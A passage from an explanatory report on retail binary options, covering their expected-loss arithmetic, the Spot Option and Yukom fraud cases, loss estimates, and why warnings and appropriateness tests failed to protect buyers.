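# Retail binary options fraud and the limits of disclosure as consumer protection for AI products

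## What is a binary option, and why do most buyers lose?

A binary option is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and usually nothing if it does not. The event nearly always concerns a price, such as whether gold will be higher in thirty seconds or whether a share index will close above a certain level. From the late 2000s, firms sold these contracts online to retail clients, meaning members of the public rather than professional investors. Some firms held licences and sold a real product on terms that made most customers lose, while others simply took the customers' money. Regulators issued warnings for years while the losses continued, and between 2016 and 2021 authorities in Europe, Australia and elsewhere banned sales to the public. Many of the rules that lawmakers now write for AI products take the same approach as those warnings, requiring firms to tell people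 something and leaving the choice to them. How much that can achieve depends on what the customer faces, which for binary options can be worked out fairly exactly with a few lines of arithmetic.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, describes a typical trade in *Product Intervention Analysis Measure on Binary Options* (2018), which sets out the numbers behind its ban. At 9.30 in the morning, a customer pays €100 for a contract on a large stock index. If the index is higher at 4pm than it was at 9.30, the customer receives €180, a profit of €80. Otherwise, the customer loses the €100. The profit is the same however much the index rises. Most real contracts ran for much less than a day. At one Australian provider, the average contract lasted under six minutes and some lasted thirty seconds, according to *Product intervention* (2021), an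 impact statement from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

Sellers used many names for binary options, including "digital options" and "countdowns", so regulators define them by their payoff. ESMA (2026) could therefore remind firms that "event contracts" on prediction markets, where people trade on yes-or-no questions about the future, count as binary options if they qualify as financial instruments.

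An ordinary option, by contrast, gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at an agreed price, and the right is worth more the further the market moves past that price. This makes it useful as a hedge, a trade that offsets a loss elsewhere. An investor who owns a share worth €100 and the right to sell it at €95 can lose no more than €5, plus the cost of the option, whether the share falls to €90 or €40. A binary option that pays €10 if the share ends below €95 would cover the whole loss at €90 but only a sixth of it at €40. The fixed payment therefore covers a smaller part of the loss in a crash, when the investor most needs a hedge. A binary option that expires in six minutes is also poorly suited to protecting a share that its owner means to keep for years.

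### The arithmetic of one trade

Let p be the probability that the buyer wins, and r the payout rate, meaning the profit on a winning trade as a fraction of the stake. For each unit staked the buyer gets back 1 + r with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The expected return, which is the average gain or loss per trade if the buyer made the same trade many times, is therefore

p(1 + r) − 1

and it reaches zero when p equals 1/(1 + r), the break-even probability.

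The *CFTC/SEC Investor Alert*, from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a customer who pays $50 for a binary option. The contract promises a 50% return if a company's share price ends above $5 and pays nothing otherwise. If the chance of winning is 50%, the expected return is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1, or −25%. The customer loses an average of $12.50 per trade and would have to be right two times in three to break even.

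Terms were often better than that, but still unfavorable to the buyer. With r at 80%, as in the European example, the expected return is 0.5 × 1.8 − 1, or −10%, and the buyer has to be right 55.6% of the time to break even. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) against Spot Option, an Israeli company that ran a trading platform for hundreds of brands, gives its typical terms as a profit of 70% to 85% on a correct prediction and a loss of 90% to 100% on a wrong one. At even odds, the buyer loses an average of 2.5% to 15% of the stake per trade. A sample screen from the platform showed a $25 stake that would return $44 or nothing, for an expected return of −12%.

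All of this assumes that a buyer has an even chance of winning. ASIC's reason is that market prices move more or less at random over a few minutes. ESMA checked the assumption against the standard model for pricing options, for contracts lasting from five minutes to thirty days, and found that 50% was a close approximation.

Buyers still lose money on average on contracts that win more often, because the seller lowers the payout. ESMA gives an example from a large provider's price list, in which the probability of winning was 87.85% and a winning €100 stake returned €111.70. The buyer would need to win 89.5% of the time to break even, so the average loss is about 1.9% of the stake.

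A product with a negative expected return can still be worth buying. Insurance has one, and people sensibly buy it because it pays out when they need money most. ESMA objects that binary options offer no comparable benefit to offset the expected loss. They hedge badly and, unlike shares, give the buyer no stake in a company's growth, which leaves only speculation.

### Why repetition makes the loss nearly certain

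Losing 10% on average does not sound ruinous, and on a single trade the buyer wins half the time. Few customers stopped at one. To find the chance of being ahead after a run of equal trades, one first works out how many wins the buyer needs. After 20 trades of €100 at an 80% payout, 11 wins and 9 losses leave the buyer €20 down, while 12 wins and 8 losses leave the buyer €160 up, so 12 is the minimum. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of wins, then puts the chance of 12 or more at about 25%. The same calculation for longer runs gives these figures:

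| Trades of €100 | Wins needed to be ahead | Chance of being ahead | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | −€10 |
| 20 | 12 | 25% | −€200 |
| 100 | 56 | 14% | −€1,000 |
| 150 | 84 | 8% | −€1,500 |
| 1,000 | 556 | 0.02% | −€10,000 |

Buyers become more likely to lose the more they trade, because the average loss grows in proportion to the number of trades, while the typical swing around it (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 trades the average loss is ten stakes and the typical swing is nine, so a fair number of lucky buyers are still in profit. After 1,000 trades the average loss is a hundred stakes and the typical swing is about 28, so a buyer has to beat the average by about three and a half times the typical swing to come out ahead. Changing the size of the stakes does not help, because the expected loss is still 10% of all the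 money staked.

Data from real firms fit the model well. At three providers that gave ESMA figures for 2015 to 2017, customers won between 45% and 54% of trades, yet between 74% and 85% of accounts lost money overall. At one of these firms, the average client made between 100 and 200 trades a year. These figures are self-reported and unaudited, but firms have little motive to exaggerate their customers' losses. In one Australian provider's data for the year to November 2019, ASIC found that the share of clients who were down rose from 67% in any given week to 74% over any three months and 78% over the year. Only 2.7% made A$500 or more.

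Some buyers did profit, and some believed they had done so through skill, but luck could account for most of the winners. At the firms in ESMA's data, 15% to 17% of the accounts that traded simple up-or-down contracts or the firm's whole range ended ahead. Luck alone would put about 14% ahead after 100 trades, and more among those who traded less. These figures are too coarse to rule out that a few buyers had some skill. Moneysmart, the Australian government's consumer finance site, reports that in the 13 months before Australia's ban, losing accounts lost A$15.7 million in total and winning accounts made A$1.7 million.

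### The seller on the other side of the trade

Most of the money that buyers lost went to the seller. On a stock exchange, a buyer usually trades with another investor, and the exchange earns a fee whichever of them profits. A firm that sold binary options to the public was typically the counterparty, meaning it took the other side of the trade and gained what the customer lost. A bookmaker also profits from losing bets, but it does not normally declare the result of the race. ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) states that the provider of a binary option both set the price at the start and determined the payment at the end.

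Firms can profit well from this arrangement without cheating. The odds that make a customer almost certain to lose over 1,000 trades make a firm that takes the other side of millions almost certain to gain. In 2018 Australia's five licensed providers entered into about 140 million transactions and took A$490 million in trading revenue, or roughly A$3.50 a trade. ASIC treated that revenue as a fair estimate of their clients' net losses. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made a similar calculation for its own ban. Its *Regulator Assessment* (2019) estimates that firms would forgo about £17 million in revenue a year and that consumers would gain the same amount, because each pound of profit forgone was a pound that customers would keep.

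Some providers let customers sell a contract back early. A customer who does so avoids losing the whole stake but pays the firm a second margin. In ESMA's example, a customer buys an option for €100 that pays €190 if it wins. An hour later the price has fallen and the chance of winning is down to 25%, so the contract is worth €47.50. The firm offers €45 for it and will sell another at the same time for €50.

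Being the counterparty also gives the firm a reason and a means to cheat. If a contract depends on whether a price is a fraction above or below a line at one instant, the firm can turn a payout into a profit by slightly changing the reported price or delaying expiry by a few seconds. ESMA called the conflict of interest unmanageable. Its concern was the incentive this structure creates, which does not mean that every licensed firm cheated.

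### Bad odds and fraud

A customer could lose money in two separate ways. In a legal sale at bad odds, the firm holds a licence, the trade is real, and the firm pays the winners, but customers lose because p(1 + r) is less than one. In a fraud, the operator does not follow the published terms. Some of the complaints that the CFTC and SEC describe concern software that extended the countdown on a winning trade until it lost, and others concern platforms that ignored withdrawal requests. Rigged software lets the operator make p as low as it likes. A refused withdrawal reduces the payout to nothing, so the expected return is −100% however well the customer predicts the market.

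A single firm can combine bad odds with fraud. The SEC alleged that Spot Option set payout terms that nearly guaranteed losses and also manipulated its platform to increase them. ASIC found even licensed providers promoting their contracts as "limited risk", when the only limit was that customers could not lose more than their stake. The two causes of loss need different remedies, because the 10% disadvantage would remain even if regulators caught every fraudster, and better odds would not help a customer whose broker had stopped answering the phone.

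### What a regulator can do

Regulators have three main kinds of rule. Disclosure rules require sellers to give customers information, including warnings. Conduct rules govern how sellers behave, for example by banning false claims. Product intervention lets a regulator ban or restrict the product itself, whatever the seller has told customers.

In 2018 ESMA applied disclosure, a conduct rule and product intervention together to a related product, the contract for difference (CFD), which is a bet, usually with borrowed exposure, on how far a price moves. The disclosure rule required each provider to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money over the past year. The conduct rule barred providers from offering bonuses to attract trading. The product intervention capped borrowed exposure at 30 times the customer's own money for major currencies and twice for cryptocurrencies.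 For binary options, ESMA considered milder limits, such as a maximum stake or a minimum contract length, but rejected them because the expected return would have stayed negative. FCA's *Product intervention measures for retail binary options* (2019) gives much the same reason for the British ban, that the pricing itself made most customers lose.

Disclosure doesn't change the product or its price, so it can protect buyers only by influencing their decisions. Buyers have to notice the information, understand it and be willing to act on it, often despite the seller's advertising. With binary options, understanding is the hard part. An honest statement of the terms (win €80 or lose €100, at even odds) describes a single trade, and the reader has to work out from it that a buyer has an 86% chance of being behind after a hundred trades. ASIC's *Product intervention* (2019), the consultation paper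 that preceded the Australian ban, concluded that disclosure alone did not get people to this understanding, because they are poor judges of risk and probability. Eleven customers wrote to ASIC to oppose the ban, and six of them said they traded on an informed basis in pursuit of profit. If they were right about themselves, disclosure had worked for them and the ban took away a choice. ASIC had no data on how many clients they represented.

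Disclosure also assumes that the seller will state the facts truthfully and that some authority can act against it if it does not. A licensed firm more or less meets these conditions, even if it has a strong incentive to put the facts in small print. A firm that never intends to pay out can copy the official warning word for word onto its website without losing anything.

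## How did the fraud work, and how much did people lose?

Most of the fraud happened by telephone. A website took the deposits and displayed the trades, while salespeople in call centers, many of them in Tel Aviv, talked customers into sending more money. Two sets of US court cases show the method in most detail. They concern Spot Option, an Israeli platform company sued by the SEC, and Yukom Communications, an Israeli sales company whose main websites, BinaryBook and BigOption, ran on Spot Option's platform. The evidence on Yukom is stronger, because a jury heard it over three weeks in 2019 and convicted the chief executive, Lee Elbaz. Spot Option never answered the SEC's allegations, so no trial tested them.

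### One customer's path

The fraud usually began with an advert on a search page, in a web banner or in a video. The SEC alleged that Spot Option made some of the videos itself and promoted binary options in them as the quickest way to make "substantial profits" from financial decisions. In Britain the firms advertised openly until the press exposed them in late 2016. Banc de Binary sponsored the football clubs Liverpool and Southampton, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Binary options boss convicted of $145m fraud*. A customer could reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked such a firm.

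Then a salesperson called. Yukom's staff gave false names and qualifications and said they were working from London, according to trial evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Israeli Company Sentenced to 22 Years in Prison*. The department's *United States v. Lee Elbaz* records that Yair Hadar used the name "Steven Gold" and Liora Welles used "Lindsay Cole". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Binary options boss exposed by Bureau jailed for 22 years* (2019) found that many companies supported the London claim with a mailing address in the City of London and British phone numbers that connected to Tel Aviv.

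Salespeople worked from a script. In the version that the SEC attributed to Spot Option, the salesperson says that most clients make thousands of dollars a month in their spare time, and that newcomers need no experience because the firm will teach them to predict the market. The salesperson also calls a first deposit of $4,000 to $5,000 "small." Yukom's staff claimed to represent customers' interests, although the websites' owners profited from customers' losses. That lie made the rest of the pitch easier to believe, since customers who knew the truth would have had little reason to take the salesperson's advice.

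The first trades often went well. This could be luck, since a buyer wins about half of all short trades, but the SEC alleged that the platform could also arrange it. Spot Option gave each customer a low, medium or high "risk" setting, which affected how likely their later trades were to win. Partner firms asked for the low setting when they wanted a hesitant customer to deposit more, and one employee wanted a customer kept on it until more money came in. Customers who won too much went onto the high setting. A Spot Option employee wrote "Let's hope he will keep trading" to a partner about one such winner.

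Spot Option's model call center used "conversion" staff to win a customer's first deposit, then "retention" staff to get as much as possible after it. Commission depended on deposits minus withdrawals. In one script, the retention salesperson pointed to a 50% gain over two days, extrapolated it to 600% a month, and asked the customer to imagine that return on a larger balance.

Customers were then offered a bonus, which looked like free money added to the account. Under its terms, they could not withdraw anything, including their own deposit, until they had placed trades worth at least 25 times the bonus. A customer who deposited $1,000 and accepted a $1,000 bonus would have to place $25,000 of trades. At the average loss of 12% on Spot Option's sample screen, those trades would lose $3,000, more than the $2,000 in the account. With a $200 bonus, the customer would have to place $5,000 of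 trades and would lose $600 on average, half of the $1,200 in the account. Staff offered customers who had lost heavily another bonus as a way to win some of the money back.

When customers asked to withdraw their money, the sellers stalled with excuses and then stopped taking calls. Former Yukom employees testified that they had orders to lie to get deposits and to do everything possible to prevent withdrawals. Customers who lost all their money in trades might never have learned that they couldn't have withdrawn it.

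The last stage, a false offer of a refund, could come years later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Yakov Cohen, et al* warns of callers who claim to be from the department, the FBI or an accounting firm working for them. The callers promise a refund and ask for a driver's license and bank details. They appear to target people who once sent money to binary options firms, and lists of such people existed. In 2016, a whistleblower gave journalists files that named thousands of victims in 50 countries and the sums they had lost.

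### One platform behind hundreds of brands

Banc de Binary and BinaryBook looked like separate brokers to customers, but the SEC alleged that both sold from the same platform, run by Spot Option, which claimed to have more than 300 such "partners". Spot Option supplied a "business in a package": a website, trading software, card payments, a customer database, sales training and round-the-clock risk management. A new partner could open under its own brand in four to six weeks. Amazon and Google provided server space and suppliers such as Nasdaq provided price data, so parts of what customers saw were genuine.

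The partner was the counterparty on every trade. It paid Spot Option a starting fee and then a monthly fee, usually a percentage of customers' deposits minus their withdrawals. Everyone from the telephone salesperson to the platform's owner therefore earned more when customers withdrew less. According to the SEC, neither Spot Option nor its partners properly told customers this. To advertise how profitable the business was, Spot Option told prospective partners that the average investor lost 80% of their money within five months.

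Spot Option set the payouts, but how fast customers lost money depended on how much they traded. One account manager told a partner that customers' monthly trades should total seven to ten times their deposits, because "[p]eople lose their money very fast" that way. At an average loss of 10% per trade, that much trading would lose customers 70% to 100% of their deposits. Another partner's customers had traded only four times their deposits, which would cost them about 40%, and Spot Option called the month "very bad". The company's president, Ran Amiran, had the default stake on some contracts raised from $5 to $10 after an internal analysis found that this increased trading by 20%.

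These methods could account for most of the losses without any rigging. According to Spot Option's own reports, customers lost an average of 72% of their principal between January 2014 and September 2017, and each month from December 2014 to June 2016 they withdrew only 18% to 25% of what they deposited. The alleged risk settings would have mattered most for stopping winners and encouraging reluctant customers to deposit.

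The case ended without a trial. Amiran settled in November 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to pay $199,873 under the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Ran Amiran* (2021). Spot Option and its founder, Malhaz Pinhas Patarkazishvili, never responded, so the court entered a default judgment against them in January 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Final Judgment as to Malhaz Pinhas Patarkazishvili and Spot Option, Ltd* (2023) orders the company to pay $140.6 million and the founder $87.6 million. Both amounts include the same $74.3 million in profits and interest, for which the two are jointly liable, so the most the SEC could collect from them, including their separate penalties, is about $153.9 million. The company appeared to have no business left by the time the SEC sued.

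### Yukom and BeeOptions

The CFTC (2019) alleged that about 95% of customers lost money at Yukom, one of the call-center businesses that sold binary options. At the licensed European firms that reported to ESMA, 74% to 85% of accounts lost money. The CFTC said the trades were only entries in the companies' own books and that the companies manipulated results to make customers lose. It quoted an email from Elbaz to her sales staff: "This is not a cemetery here! It is a boiler room!" A boiler room is an office where salespeople push bad or fake investments over the phone.

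In August 2019 the jury found Elbaz guilty of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud, the US offense of using electronic communications to defraud. In December the judge sentenced her to 22 years in prison. Most of her staff pleaded guilty, and their sentences ranged from time already served to three years. Yakov Cohen, another defendant, received five and a half years in 2024, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders International Enterprise To Pay Over $451 Million*.

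The appeals court upheld Elbaz's prison term. One issue was whether US law could reach a fraud run from Israel. According to Justia's *US v. Lee Elbaz, No. 20-4019 (4th Cir. 2022)*, the judges agreed that the wire fraud law does not apply abroad, but held that she had committed the crime in the United States by misusing communications there. Her three wire fraud counts rested on three transmissions to victims in Maryland. The court set aside only the order that she repay $28 million, which it found too broad, and sent the case back for a new order. The full appeals court later declined to rehear the case, according to FX News Group's *Court dashes binary options fraudster Lee Elbaz's attempt for case rehearing*.

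In January 2025 a federal judge in the CFTC's own case ordered Elbaz, two other people and their companies to pay a much larger sum, $451.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overseas Firms to Pay $451.6 Million in US Bogus Options Case* (2025).

BeeOptions was a separate operation, run through a Seychelles company called Blue Moon Investments. In March 2024 a Texas court found that the company, with Jonathan Cartu, Leeav Peretz and Nati Peretz, had misled customers about risk and manipulated some trades. It had taken $51.2 million from customers in the United States since September 2015. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Binary Options Firm and Owners to Pay* (2024) puts the total owed at over $204 million, which consists of the $51.2 million the defendants were ordered to give up and a penalty three times as large. This too was a default judgment, so the findings have legal force, but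 nobody argued the defendants' side.

### What victims got back

The court orders contain little information about how much customers recovered. The CFTC (2019) warned Yukom's victims that even if a court ordered the offenders to repay them (restitution), they might not get their money back because the offenders might not have enough left. Money paid under the Spot Option judgment goes to the SEC, which may propose a plan for distributing it.

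In the Yukom cases, restitution orders against fifteen people other than Elbaz add up to about $36 million. Courts made several of these people jointly liable for the same losses, so the total owed to victims is probably lower. Cohen owes $7 million and Elad Bigelman owes $3.8 million, each jointly with Elbaz. The amount each person has paid is not public.

The clearest figure for how much customers got back comes from the FBI, as reported in Finance Magnates' *Jailed Binary Options Boss Ordered to Return $7 Million*. Yukom's brands took roughly $145 million and returned about $20 million, or 14%, to investors. The brands made these payments during the fraud, so they were probably mostly ordinary withdrawals rather than compensation.

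### How much did people lose?

Even for Yukom, which a criminal court examined closely, official estimates range widely. Prosecutors calculated total losses of $140.3 million shortly before the sentencing, according to Nikolova, in *DOJ to hold binary options fraudster Lee Elbaz liable for $140.3m*. By 2020 they were seeking only what they considered a conservative $28 million in restitution, as Nikolova, in *Court orders binary options fraudster Lee Elbaz to pay $28m in restitution*, reported. The widely quoted $145 million comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Israeli Company Found Guilty*, where it describes the value of the options that Yukom marketed. The figures measure different things:

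| Yukom figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $145 million | Binary options marketed by fraud | Prosecutors' statement after the verdict |
| $140.3 million | All victims' losses | Prosecutors' estimate, 2019 |
| Over $106 million | Losses on transactions involving agents of Yukom and two associated companies | Estimate in the restitution proceedings, 2020 |
| Over $103 million | Money accepted from customers since March 2014 | CFTC allegation, 2019 |
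| $28 million | Restitution from Elbaz | Court order, set aside in 2022 |

The SEC (2021) alleged that Spot Option and its executives deceived US investors out of more than $100 million. The court's default judgment put the company's net profits from the conduct at $56.5 million. Both figures can be right because Spot Option's partners kept a share of the money investors lost.

Complaints to the police cover more companies but only those victims who came forward. The FBI received four complaints about binary options in 2011 and hundreds in 2016. The increase shows that the problem grew, though some of it may reflect greater publicity. The complaints greatly undercount the victims. Prosecutors said that Elbaz alone had defrauded thousands of people, although not all of them were in the United States and the fraud lasted several years.

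UK police reported 2,065 victims with losses of almost £60 million and an average loss of £22,811. These numbers cannot all be right, because 2,065 victims losing an average of £22,811 would have lost £47.1 million in total. Most likely, someone swapped two digits in the number of victims. With 2,605 victims, the same average would give a total of £59.4 million.

The UK figure for 2017 was £87,410 a day, or about £32 million over a year. Like the total, it includes only losses that victims reported. Many had reasons not to report, such as embarrassment or not knowing which country's police to call. Customers who lost money on trades, whether fairly or through rigged software, might have blamed only bad luck. A refused withdrawal is much easier to recognize as a crime, so people who traded away their whole balance before trying to withdraw any of it are probably missing from the complaints.

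The largest figure is also the least certain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported an estimate that the fraud brought in $5 billion to $10 billion a year at its height, but did not explain it. The range can be roughly checked against Yukom, which averaged about $48 million a year if it took $145 million over the three years that prosecutors examined. Reaching $5 billion would require more than 100 companies of that size, and reaching $10 billion would require more than 200. Hundreds of binary options companies operated from Tel Aviv, but journalists described Yukom as a major one, so it is unlikely that 200 others were as large. Losses in the billions are plausible, but the upper end of the range looks too high.

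Fraud also appears to have cost British customers more than the legal trade did. The FCA estimated that customers of the UK's four licensed firms lost about £17 million a year, while reported fraud losses in 2017 were £32 million. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different periods and come from different methods, but the real gap is wider because many victims did not report their losses. Even strict rules could address only the smaller part of the harm if they applied only to licensed firms.

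### Why Israel, and why enforcement took so long

Companies in Israel could sell binary options to customers abroad until the country banned the industry in October 2017. A nearby supplier, Spot Option, sold them the software and trained their staff. They could also hire people who spoke customers' languages. Of the three Yukom salespeople who settled with the CFTC in September 2019, two were living in California and one in Florida. Israel already had companies that found customers for online gambling, and much the same skills apply to binary options. The industry probably also benefited from having so many foreign victims, who had little influence over Israeli politicians and police.

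Police elsewhere could do little with a single complaint. An officer in Britain who looked into BigOption would have found a salesperson with an invented name, a false claim to be working in London, and a company registered in the Marshall Islands. The five companies that the CFTC sued over Yukom had registrations in seven places, including Mauritius, Anguilla and Gibraltar, and customers' money passed through offshore accounts in the names of other entities. In the BeeOptions case, the agency thanked ten regulators outside the United States for their help. Each country's authorities saw only their own residents' complaints, and only the whistleblower's files connected victims in 50 countries. The files also helped US prosecutors build the case against Elbaz.

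The sellers could also move much faster than the courts. A partner could launch a brand in about a month, but the SEC sued Spot Option in 2021 over sales that began in 2012. The BeeOptions order came more than eight years after the conduct it covers began. Action against individual brands left the platform running. The SEC alleged that after US authorities sued others in the industry, Spot Option told partners with American customers to move their websites to other servers and kept giving those customers access to its platform.

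US criminal prosecutions also depended on defendants being within reach. Agents were able to arrest Elbaz in September 2017 because she had flown to New York. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2019 that most of the bigger players, who had made vast profits, had kept away from the selling and were not expected to face any consequences.

Unlicensed selling has not stopped, even in Israel. In September 2026, the country's securities regulator sent prosecutors a file on suspected offers to Israelis, some through social media, to trade on Pocket Option, an unlicensed platform (NEWSru.co.il, *Управление ценных бумаг передало в госпрокуратуру дело о незаконной торговле бинарными опционами*, 2026).

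## What were buyers told, and why did the warnings fail?

Before the bans, people considering binary options could have seen warnings in several places. Licensed firms in the EU had to put risk warnings on their websites and adverts, and use an appropriateness test to check whether a customer knew enough to trade a complex product without advice. Regulators issued public alerts, and some, including the FCA and the CFTC, published lists of firms that took customers without a licence. The FCA also ran ScamSmart, a website that helps people recognize investment scams.

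The CFTC and SEC published alerts on binary options in 2013. In February of that year, ESMA and the European Banking Authority warned the public about CFDs. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *EBA/ESMA* (2013), they advised people to consider trading only if they had extensive experience of volatile markets, fully understood the product and had enough time to manage the investment. In July 2016 ESMA updated its guidance to firms on explaining the risks and running the appropriateness test, as CMS (2016) reported. Complaints to the FBI about binary options still rose sharply between 2011 and 2016. The alerts may have slowed this growth, but they did not stop it.

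Britain tried a public warning campaign before banning retail binary options. When the FCA consulted on stricter rules in 2016, some respondents asked for measures short of regulation, and the FCA updated its ScamSmart page in response. In 2017 victims reported losing about £32 million to binary options fraud. Nobody knows what the losses would have been without the campaign, but the FCA introduced the ban in 2019.

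### The appropriateness test

The appropriateness test added a check on each customer before the sale. The firm asked about the customer's knowledge and experience and decided whether the customer could understand the product's risks. If the customer could not, or gave too little information to judge, the firm had to give a warning but could then sell the product anyway. ESMA noted in 2018 that a "simple warning" was therefore enough to let retail investors buy products that firms should not have been selling to them.

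In early 2017, firms covering more than 70% of the UK CFD market gave the FCA figures on their clients. Between 20% and 48% of retail clients had failed the test and gone on to trade after seeing a standard warning, according to the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2018). At some firms, then, nearly half of the retail clients were people the firm itself had judged unsuited to the product. The figures don't show how many people the warning deterred, because they leave out anyone who read it and gave up.

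Firms designed and scored the appropriateness test themselves, and every customer they turned away cost them revenue. In 2016 the FCA found shortcomings, including inadequate risk warnings, at every firm it examined, and a follow-up review later that year found similar problems. The test also covered only knowledge and experience, so a customer who understood the product but could not afford the losses could still pass.

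For most of the period, the test did not apply to binary options firms based in Britain, because the law there treated the product as gambling. The FCA took over regulation from the Gambling Commission only in January 2018, when new EU rules took effect. ESMA's ban followed six months later.

In its response to the FCA's proposed ban, the French markets regulator, the AMF, called product intervention a last resort. At least for binary options listed on an exchange, it suggested enforcing the test first, without letting customers assess their own knowledge. The FCA replied that existing rules could not solve the problem, because the pricing itself made most clients lose. This is a strong argument, because a customer who fully understands that a contract loses 10% on average has no reason to buy it for profit. Almost anyone who passed a rigorous test should then decide not to buy. A strict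 test, applied honestly, would have come close to a ban with an exception for people who knowingly gamble.

Australia later had the same problem under a different law. Since October 2021, firms there have had to define which customers a product suits and take reasonable steps to sell it only to them. In *Risky business* (2026), the regulator ASIC reported on its tests of the sign-up process at 48 CFD firms. Some firms asked leading questions or let customers simply declare themselves suitable. Some had no "knock-out" questions and signed up people who were plainly outside the target market. These weaknesses had lasted four years under a law meant to prevent them. After ASIC intervened with individual firms, 44 improved their questionnaires.

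### Three reasons why the losses continued

Some buyers saw a true warning and bought anyway. Others dealt with a seller who hid the warning or persuaded them to ignore it. The rest dealt with criminals, who gave them no true information.

The customers who failed the appropriateness test and traded anyway are the clearest case of a true warning that did not change the decision. The FCA attributes much of this to overconfidence. Even when 78% of accounts lose money, about one in five does not, and a newcomer can easily expect to be that one. Some customers may also have accepted the losses as the price of entertainment. CFD firms asked the FCA to disregard transaction fees because, they argued, customers willingly paid them for the enjoyment of trading. For customers like that, the warning did not fail. But it is hard to believe that they were the majority, because the losses were large relative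 to what some customers earned. UK retail clients lost £268 million on CFDs between August and October 2017, or roughly £960 for each account active in a typical month, and the average customer at one firm earned between £15,000 and £30,000 a year.

In other cases, the sales pitch outweighed the warning. A British review in 2009 found that CFD firms' risk warnings were often "disguised, diminished or obscured", and that some firms did not tell clients they could lose more than they had deposited. Firms also offered bonuses and gifts such as holidays, cars and electronics. ESMA concluded that investors could see these offers as a central feature of the product and fail to weigh the risk. The offers often required a minimum number of trades, as Spot Option's bonuses did. Salespeople also have an advantage over any written warning because they can keep calling back to answer new doubts after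 the customer has read it.

This problem has outlasted binary options. ASIC found significant faults on the websites of 46 CFD firms. Most greatly overstated the benefits and did not adequately disclose the risks. All were unclear or inconsistent about what they sold, for example by advertising "shares" when the product was a bet on share prices.

Rules on warnings don't constrain criminal sellers, who ignore the law. Yukom's staff lied even about their own names. According to the SEC, Spot Option had the loss figure that customers needed but used it to recruit brokers. Even an honest-looking risk warning on a fraudulent site would have misled people, because it would have described the risk that the market might move the wrong way, when the greater danger was that the firm would rig the trade or refuse to pay. Customers had to rely on regulators' alerts and lists for true information, but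 new brands opened so quickly that a list of names was always out of date.

British buyers lost roughly £17 million a year at licensed firms and £32 million to reported fraud. By this rough measure, criminal sellers account for about two thirds of the losses, and probably more. Ignored warnings and persuasive selling together explain at most the remaining third.

No data separate those two for binary options, and they overlap, since a salesperson can also pressure an overconfident customer. The CFD figures allow a rough estimate. If binary options customers behaved like CFD customers, and those who failed the test lost as much as the rest, then people who went ahead after a direct warning suffered between 7% and 17% of all British losses.

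Australia's licensed providers took about US$365 million from binary options in 2018, around two and a half times what Yukom's brands took in three years. Where the legal trade was that large, the failure of accurate warnings could explain much more of the harm.

### The strongest warning: what share of customers lose

Regulators' strongest warning is the loss percentage that EU firms selling CFDs to retail clients have had to publish since August 2018. Regulators never tried this warning on binary options, because they banned the product instead. CFDs are similar in the ways that matter most here, because the seller is usually the counterparty and most customers lose.

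The rule addressed several old tricks. According to ESMA, the warning must be prominent, in type at least as large as most of the text around it, and the firm must recalculate the percentage every three months. An account counts as losing if it made a net loss over the year, including gains and losses on open trades and after all fees. Firms must exclude accounts that held no trades during the year, so they cannot use dormant customers to improve the figure. When some firms objected that advertising platforms limited the length of their adverts, ESMA allowed a short version that gives only the percentage of losing accounts (Mondaq, 2018). The advert must then link to the full warning.

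This warning also means customers don't have to calculate the effect of repeated trades themselves. However, it omits the size of the losses, so an account that is down €10 counts the same as one that is down €29,000.

The table compares loss rates from before the rule with the latest ones. The earlier figures come from ESMA and the FCA. Among the later figures, the Spanish ones come from ESMA (2023) and the Australian one from ASIC (2026). *Poland's Forex and CFD Trader Pool Climbs 50% in 2025* (Chmiel, 2026) reports the Polish regulator's annual data, and Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* gives the figures for individual UK brokers.

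| Customers | Period | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|
| EU, national studies | Before the 2018 rule | 74–89% |
| UK, sample of accounts | Published 2016 | 82% |
| UK, seven firms | Published 2018 | 78% |
| Spain, most active firms | Published 2023 | Over 70% at most firms, near 90% at some |
| Australia, all retail clients | Year to June 2024 | 68% |
| Poland, all active clients | 2025 | 72% |
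| UK, large brokers | Latest | About 68% at IG and CMC Markets, 76% at Plus500, over 81% at Swissquote |

The 78% figure belongs with the earlier ones because the FCA calculated it from the first warnings, which covered the previous 12 months, mostly before the rule. Loss rates may have fallen a little since then, but the figures come from different countries and methods, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment* (Peshev, 2021) found that more than 80% of the clients in its sample were losing money. *Retail Broker Clients Profitability Reloaded* (Golovtchenko, 2019) found a fall in the year after the rule, but linked it more to the boom in offshore brokers. Customers who move offshore drop out of the European figures.

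The share of customers who lose is also a poor measure of whether the warning works. If the warning kept half of all would-be customers away, the other half could still lose at the same rate, leaving the percentage on the website unchanged. The number of people who trade and the total amount they lose are more useful measures.

On that measure, early results were promising. Between August and October 2018, UK firms had about 73,000 fewer active retail clients than the 279,000 a month they had a year earlier, and total losses were £77 million lower. Later figures from other countries are much worse. In Spain, the value of retail CFD trading rose by 37% in 2021. In Poland, the number of active traders grew by 40% in 2024 and by about 50% in 2025, to roughly 370,000, and Chmiel reports that their combined losses reached a record 2.68 billion zlotys. Poland is an imperfect test because, according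 to Euromoney, it let "experienced" clients borrow more than other EU countries did. Still, the loss percentage has not kept people out of this market.

### Separating the warning from the leverage limits

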